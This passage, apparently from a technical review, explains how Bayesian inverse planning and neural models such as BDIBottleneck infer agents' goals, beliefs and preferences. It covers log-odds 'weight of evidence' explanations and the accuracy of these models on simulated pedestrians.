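| Programs (ROTE) | Yes, but the code may contain no goal | Yes | Yes | The sampled programs, with weights |
| MindZero (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, through the helper's planner | The helper's plan only | The listed goals, with probabilities |
| ToMnet | Partly, as a forecast of the object taken | No | No | Probabilities for each object |
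| Supervised channels (Doering and colleagues) | Yes | Preferences do, beliefs barely | The destination, but not the route | All 24 destinations, with probabilities |

When a language model supplies the likelihoods, a person can change "Sarah wants to help" to "Sarah wants to hinder" and ask for the probability of her action again. The answer is the language model's estimate, so the probability may change by the wrong amount or not at all. A planner recalculates the probability from the costs of the available actions, and a person can check that calculation by hand in a small case.

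### What each action adds

A planner's likelihoods also let a person see which actions led to the conclusion. For two goals g and g′, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(g | a) / P(g′ | a)] = log [P(g) / P(g′)] + Σ log [P(a_t | s_t, g) / P(a_t | s_t, g′)]

The left side is the log odds, which are positive when g is more probable than g′ and zero when the two are equally probable. The sum has one term for each action. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) calls the evidence's contribution to the log odds the "weight of evidence", and cites research suggesting that people's confidence is proportional to log odds. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recommends the weight of evidence because it always compares one hypothesis with another and can be split into parts.

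Suppose β = 1 and the woman who visits the library nine days in ten walks up the corridor, takes two steps left, and then takes one step back.

| Evidence | Contribution to café over library | Log odds so far | Probability of the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her habits (the prior) | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| Walking up the corridor | 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| First step left | +2.00 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Second step left | +2.00 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
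| One step back | −2.00 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

Each contribution of 2 arises because a step in the wrong direction wastes two steps, which β converts into log odds. With β = 0.5, each step would contribute only 1. Anyone who disagrees with the result can therefore see whether they disagree about her habits, her route or her carefulness.

With two agents, a contribution to the log odds about one agent's goal can depend on an inference about the other's. In the Construction example, Bob's step west with the teal block added 1.5 to the log odds that he was helping. This figure is based on Bob being 52% sure that Alice wanted teal. If he had been certain, the step would have added 2.8, and if he had never considered teal, it would have added nothing. Checking the conclusion about Bob therefore means also checking his belief about Alice, which has its own breakdown. For example, her step east added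 0.48 in favour of teal over blue.

In a hybrid, the estimate also contains sampling noise that can't be attributed to any action. In the four-goal example, the actions favour A over B by log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39, but a run that happens to draw one A and seven Bs gives 0.54. The 0.85 difference comes entirely from the draws. Someone comparing two particular goals can avoid this noise by using the planner's likelihoods directly.

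Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, built a system that uses log odds to answer "why this goal?" and "why not that one?". It works on top of any method that outputs a probability for each goal, and they tested it with a planner-based one. In their worked example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three goals. Its first four moves fit all three equally well, and the next four favour goal 2 over goal 1:

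| Move | Log odds of goal 2 over goal 1 | What this move added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The system answers "why goal 2?" with move 8, which has the highest log odds, and "why not goal 1?" with move 5, which has the lowest. For the second question, it also plans a route to goal 1 from the agent's square before move 5 and reports that the agent would have gone up instead of right. This answer is useful because the system changes the goal and recomputes the behaviour.

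The log odds in the middle column are running totals, so if they keep rising, the last move always has the highest total, however little it added. The last column shows each move's contribution, which is its total minus the previous one. Move 5 is the strongest evidence against goal 1. Move 8 matters because it is the only move that separates goal 2 from goal 3.

People seem to find such explanations reasonable. Three annotators picked the moves that best explained the inferred goal in 15 scenarios from the box-pushing game Sokoban. The system's answers fully matched theirs in 11 scenarios for "why" questions and 14 for "why not" questions. In one scenario where they differed, the annotators included an early move that the system had given the lowest total. When they were shown both explanations afterwards, all three preferred the system's.

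In a longer study, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 people who saw explanations with 33 who saw only the inferred goals. Those who saw explanations predicted the player's goal better (p = 0.03) and rated the system as more reliable and safer. They didn't rate its predictability or their own confidence in it significantly higher. Across eight standard planning problems, the explanations added between 1.5% and 45% to the running time, most of it spent planning the "would have" routes.

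### The designer decides what can be read

These variables are readable because the researchers decided in advance what they could be. "Yellow next to teal" is clear because they limited Alice to 45 pairs of blocks, and "hindering" is clear in PHASE because the reward formula contains a social weight of −1. In the intersection experiments, only the other driver's destination could vary. The researchers had fixed the penalties for steering hard and for getting too close, which distinguish a timid driver from a bold one, so the system would have to attribute a timid driver's wide gap to a different destination.

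The breakdown by action can't show what the model leaves out. The woman who wanted the library turned left without thinking, but the model doesn't account for unthinking actions, so each step still added 2 in favour of the café.

Chandra and colleagues point out that researchers have built each of these models for a particular agent doing a particular task. Any model of someone in a maze, for instance, includes the fact that people can't walk through walls. Someone who reads only the inferred goal therefore sees little of what produced it. In a memo program, the assumptions about minds are explicit and so easier to find, but readers still have to judge whether they are true.

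The proposer is harder to inspect. The network in the Construction example gave "yellow next to red" a probability of 0.30, and nobody can say why. The reason hardly matters for goals that the planner has scored, because the weights correct for the probabilities the network assigned. It matters for goals the network left out. When the network never proposed goal A in the four-goal example, a comparison of B and C would still have looked normal, with log odds of 1.6 in favour of B.

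A user can ask "why not A?", and the planner can score goal A against everything observed so far, often in a fraction of the time exact inference takes. But the user has to think of A first. An assistant could help by listing the goals it has scored, so that a user who sees three dinner menus and no packed lunches knows what to add.

### A network with editable beliefs and preferences

Doering and colleagues try to get a readable variable without any planner at run time. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, four in each of six categories such as eating, studying and exercising. Every pedestrian has fixed preferences and a belief about which places are open. All 24 are open, but most pedestrians wrongly believe that three to five are closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a place in it that the pedestrian believes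 is open, and then a route close to the shortest.

Their network, BDIBottleneck, takes its name from the theory that beliefs and desires together produce intentions. It receives ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones, and the current trip so far. From these it makes its prediction in two steps:

1. It estimates how much the pedestrian prefers each place (the desire channel) and how likely the pedestrian is to believe that each place is open (the belief channel). Someone who used to visit a place often and has stopped may think that it is closed.
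2. A second part of the network takes these 48 numbers and a summary of the current route, and outputs a probability for each destination.

The earlier trips can affect the prediction only through a bottleneck of 48 readable numbers, but the current route bypasses this bottleneck as 64 unlabelled numbers. Training uses the simulator's true preferences, beliefs and destinations as labels, while at run time the network receives only the trips.

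Doering and colleagues compared it with five other models. One counts past visits and ignores the current route. Three are neural networks that see the current route alone, or the earlier trips as well, or the earlier trips with the same training labels as BDIBottleneck but no bottleneck. The last, which they call "informed", is Bayesian inverse planning. It scores all 24 destinations with a Boltzmann rule that closely matches how the simulator generates routes, and uses past visits as the prior. They treat it as an approximate upper limit. These are the percentages of trips on which each model's top choice was the true destination:

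| Model | Known pedestrians, half the route | 90% of the route | Whole route | New pedestrians, half the route | 90% of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Network, current route only | 28.0 | 51.5 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Network, with earlier trips | 31.5 | 47.2 | 45.8 | 28.8 | 45.2 |
| Network, with earlier trips and labels | 31.5 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
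| BDIBottleneck | 36.3 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 36.1 | 60.4 |
| Informed Bayesian model | 34.8 | 67.7 | 93.1 | 40.4 | 71.3 |

Halfway along the route, BDIBottleneck predicts destinations about as well as the Bayesian model for pedestrians it trained on and slightly worse for new ones. By the end of the route it does much worse, because the Bayesian model can infer which destination a near-shortest route leads to, while the networks average over the whole route and so give little weight to the final position.

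Each model had an advantage in the comparison. The Bayesian model received nearly the right rule for how pedestrians move, and the network received labels for beliefs and preferences that no real dataset contains. But the Bayesian model has no variable for which places a pedestrian believes are closed, so the experiment doesn't show how well a planner could infer those beliefs.

BDIBottleneck led the other networks in the table, but in a separate check with five training runs per model, the network with the same labels and no bottleneck was more accurate, at 25.3% against 19.6%. The two were about equally accurate when the data contained many more false beliefs. Doering and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck's main benefit is a set of variables that people can edit, not higher accuracy.

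### Changing what a pedestrian wants or believes

Preference edits worked well. When a pedestrian was halfway along the route, the researchers replaced the pedestrian's inferred preferences with those of someone who wanted a different category of place, such as food instead of classes, and changed nothing else. The network's probability for the new category rose by 13 to 16 percentage points when the replacement was an average of the network's own estimates, and by 32 to 35 points when the replacement put all the preference on the four places in that category.

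Editing beliefs changed the predictions much less. For trips to one of a pedestrian's three favourite places, the researchers set the pedestrian's belief about that place to "closed" and their beliefs about the others in its category to "open". The probability of the original destination fell by 1.5 percentage points for known pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, nobody sets out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had learned this rule would have reduced the probability to zero.

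Even the small drop is uncertain for known pedestrians, since trips by the same person aren't independent. Averaging each pedestrian's trips first gave a drop of 1.2 points (p = 0.052) for known pedestrians and 2.3 points (p = 0.0006) for new ones. In another analysis, not limited to favourite places, the edit raised the probability of the original destination by 0.1 to 0.2 points. After training with up to 12 of the 24 places believed closed, the edit lowered that probability by about one point.

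The belief channel may be weak because it has little to learn from. It got about 76% of individual beliefs right, while always answering "open" would have got about 86% right. The channel does detect some closures that this rule would miss. Its F1 score, which combines the share of believed closures it finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are right, was about 0.39 out of 1 on test trips, against 0 for always answering "open". The channel's score rose to 0.52 when the data contained more false beliefs.

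Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of the predicted destination by less than one point. Doering and colleagues reply that the channel is needed for questions such as "what would she do if she thought the gym was closed?" That is true, but the answers are informative only if the belief affects the predicted destination, and here it barely does.

They also checked the edits against the simulator by giving a simulated pedestrian the same new belief or preference and seeing which destination it chose. The network's top choice matched the simulator's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data, and the simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47%. Random guessing would give about 4% and 21%. So the edits carry some information about what the pedestrian would do, but usually not enough to predict the destination.

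### Does something have to score the goal at run time?

One argument for keeping a planner at run time is that it lets people check an inference about a particular person. The planner compares each goal with that person's actual steps, and anyone can rerun the comparison with another goal, another β or a new wall. BDIBottleneck's belief output is called a belief because the training labels were beliefs, and its accuracy is an average over simulated trips. Nothing tests whether it is right about the pedestrian in front of the camera. The breakdown by action also depends on the planner. BDIBottleneck's log odds would change with every step too, but only a planner lets a person trace each change to a planning cost, such as two wasted steps.

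The evidence for this position is that scoring corrects bad guesses. It more than doubled the accuracy of weak proposers in Block Words, and the household helper saved fewer steps without its planner's filter. The Bayesian model's 93% on complete routes is consistent with this. However, most of the agents in these experiments roughly matched the planner's assumptions, and a planner with the wrong reward gives a wrong answer that is just as easy to read. None of the hybrid experiments measured whether planner scoring helped people notice wrong goals sooner.

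Doering and colleagues point out that inverse planning needs someone to write down how the world works, what people value and how they choose, and that such models rarely hold outside controlled settings. The argument for supervised channels is that a network can learn these regularities from examples and still provide variables that people can read and edit. The preference edits show that this can work without a planner at run time, but the belief edits show that the prediction may not use a channel even if the channel was trained on the right labels.

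Supervised training also depends on a designer, who chose the 24 places and six categories. Adding a 25th place would mean changing the network's outputs and retraining it, whereas a planner would need only a new map. The labels are a bigger obstacle. Doering and colleagues suggest using the places people visit as evidence of their preferences, and changes of route after an announced disruption as evidence of their beliefs. They expect the beliefs to be harder. So far they have tested the network only on simulated pedestrians, one at a time and without interaction.

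The two approaches could also work together, with the network estimating the probabilities of the 24 destinations from a person's earlier trips and a planner scoring the current route. With so few destinations, the planner would need no sampling, only the distance from each point on the route to each destination. For pedestrians it was trained on, the network was slightly ahead of the Bayesian model between 40% and 60% of the route, which Doering and colleagues attribute to what it had learned from past trips. But the gain from combining them might be small, because the Bayesian model was far ahead at the end, and also ahead a quarter of the way along in tests with new sets of false beliefs (24.8% against 19.4%). Doering and colleagues don't report trying the combination.
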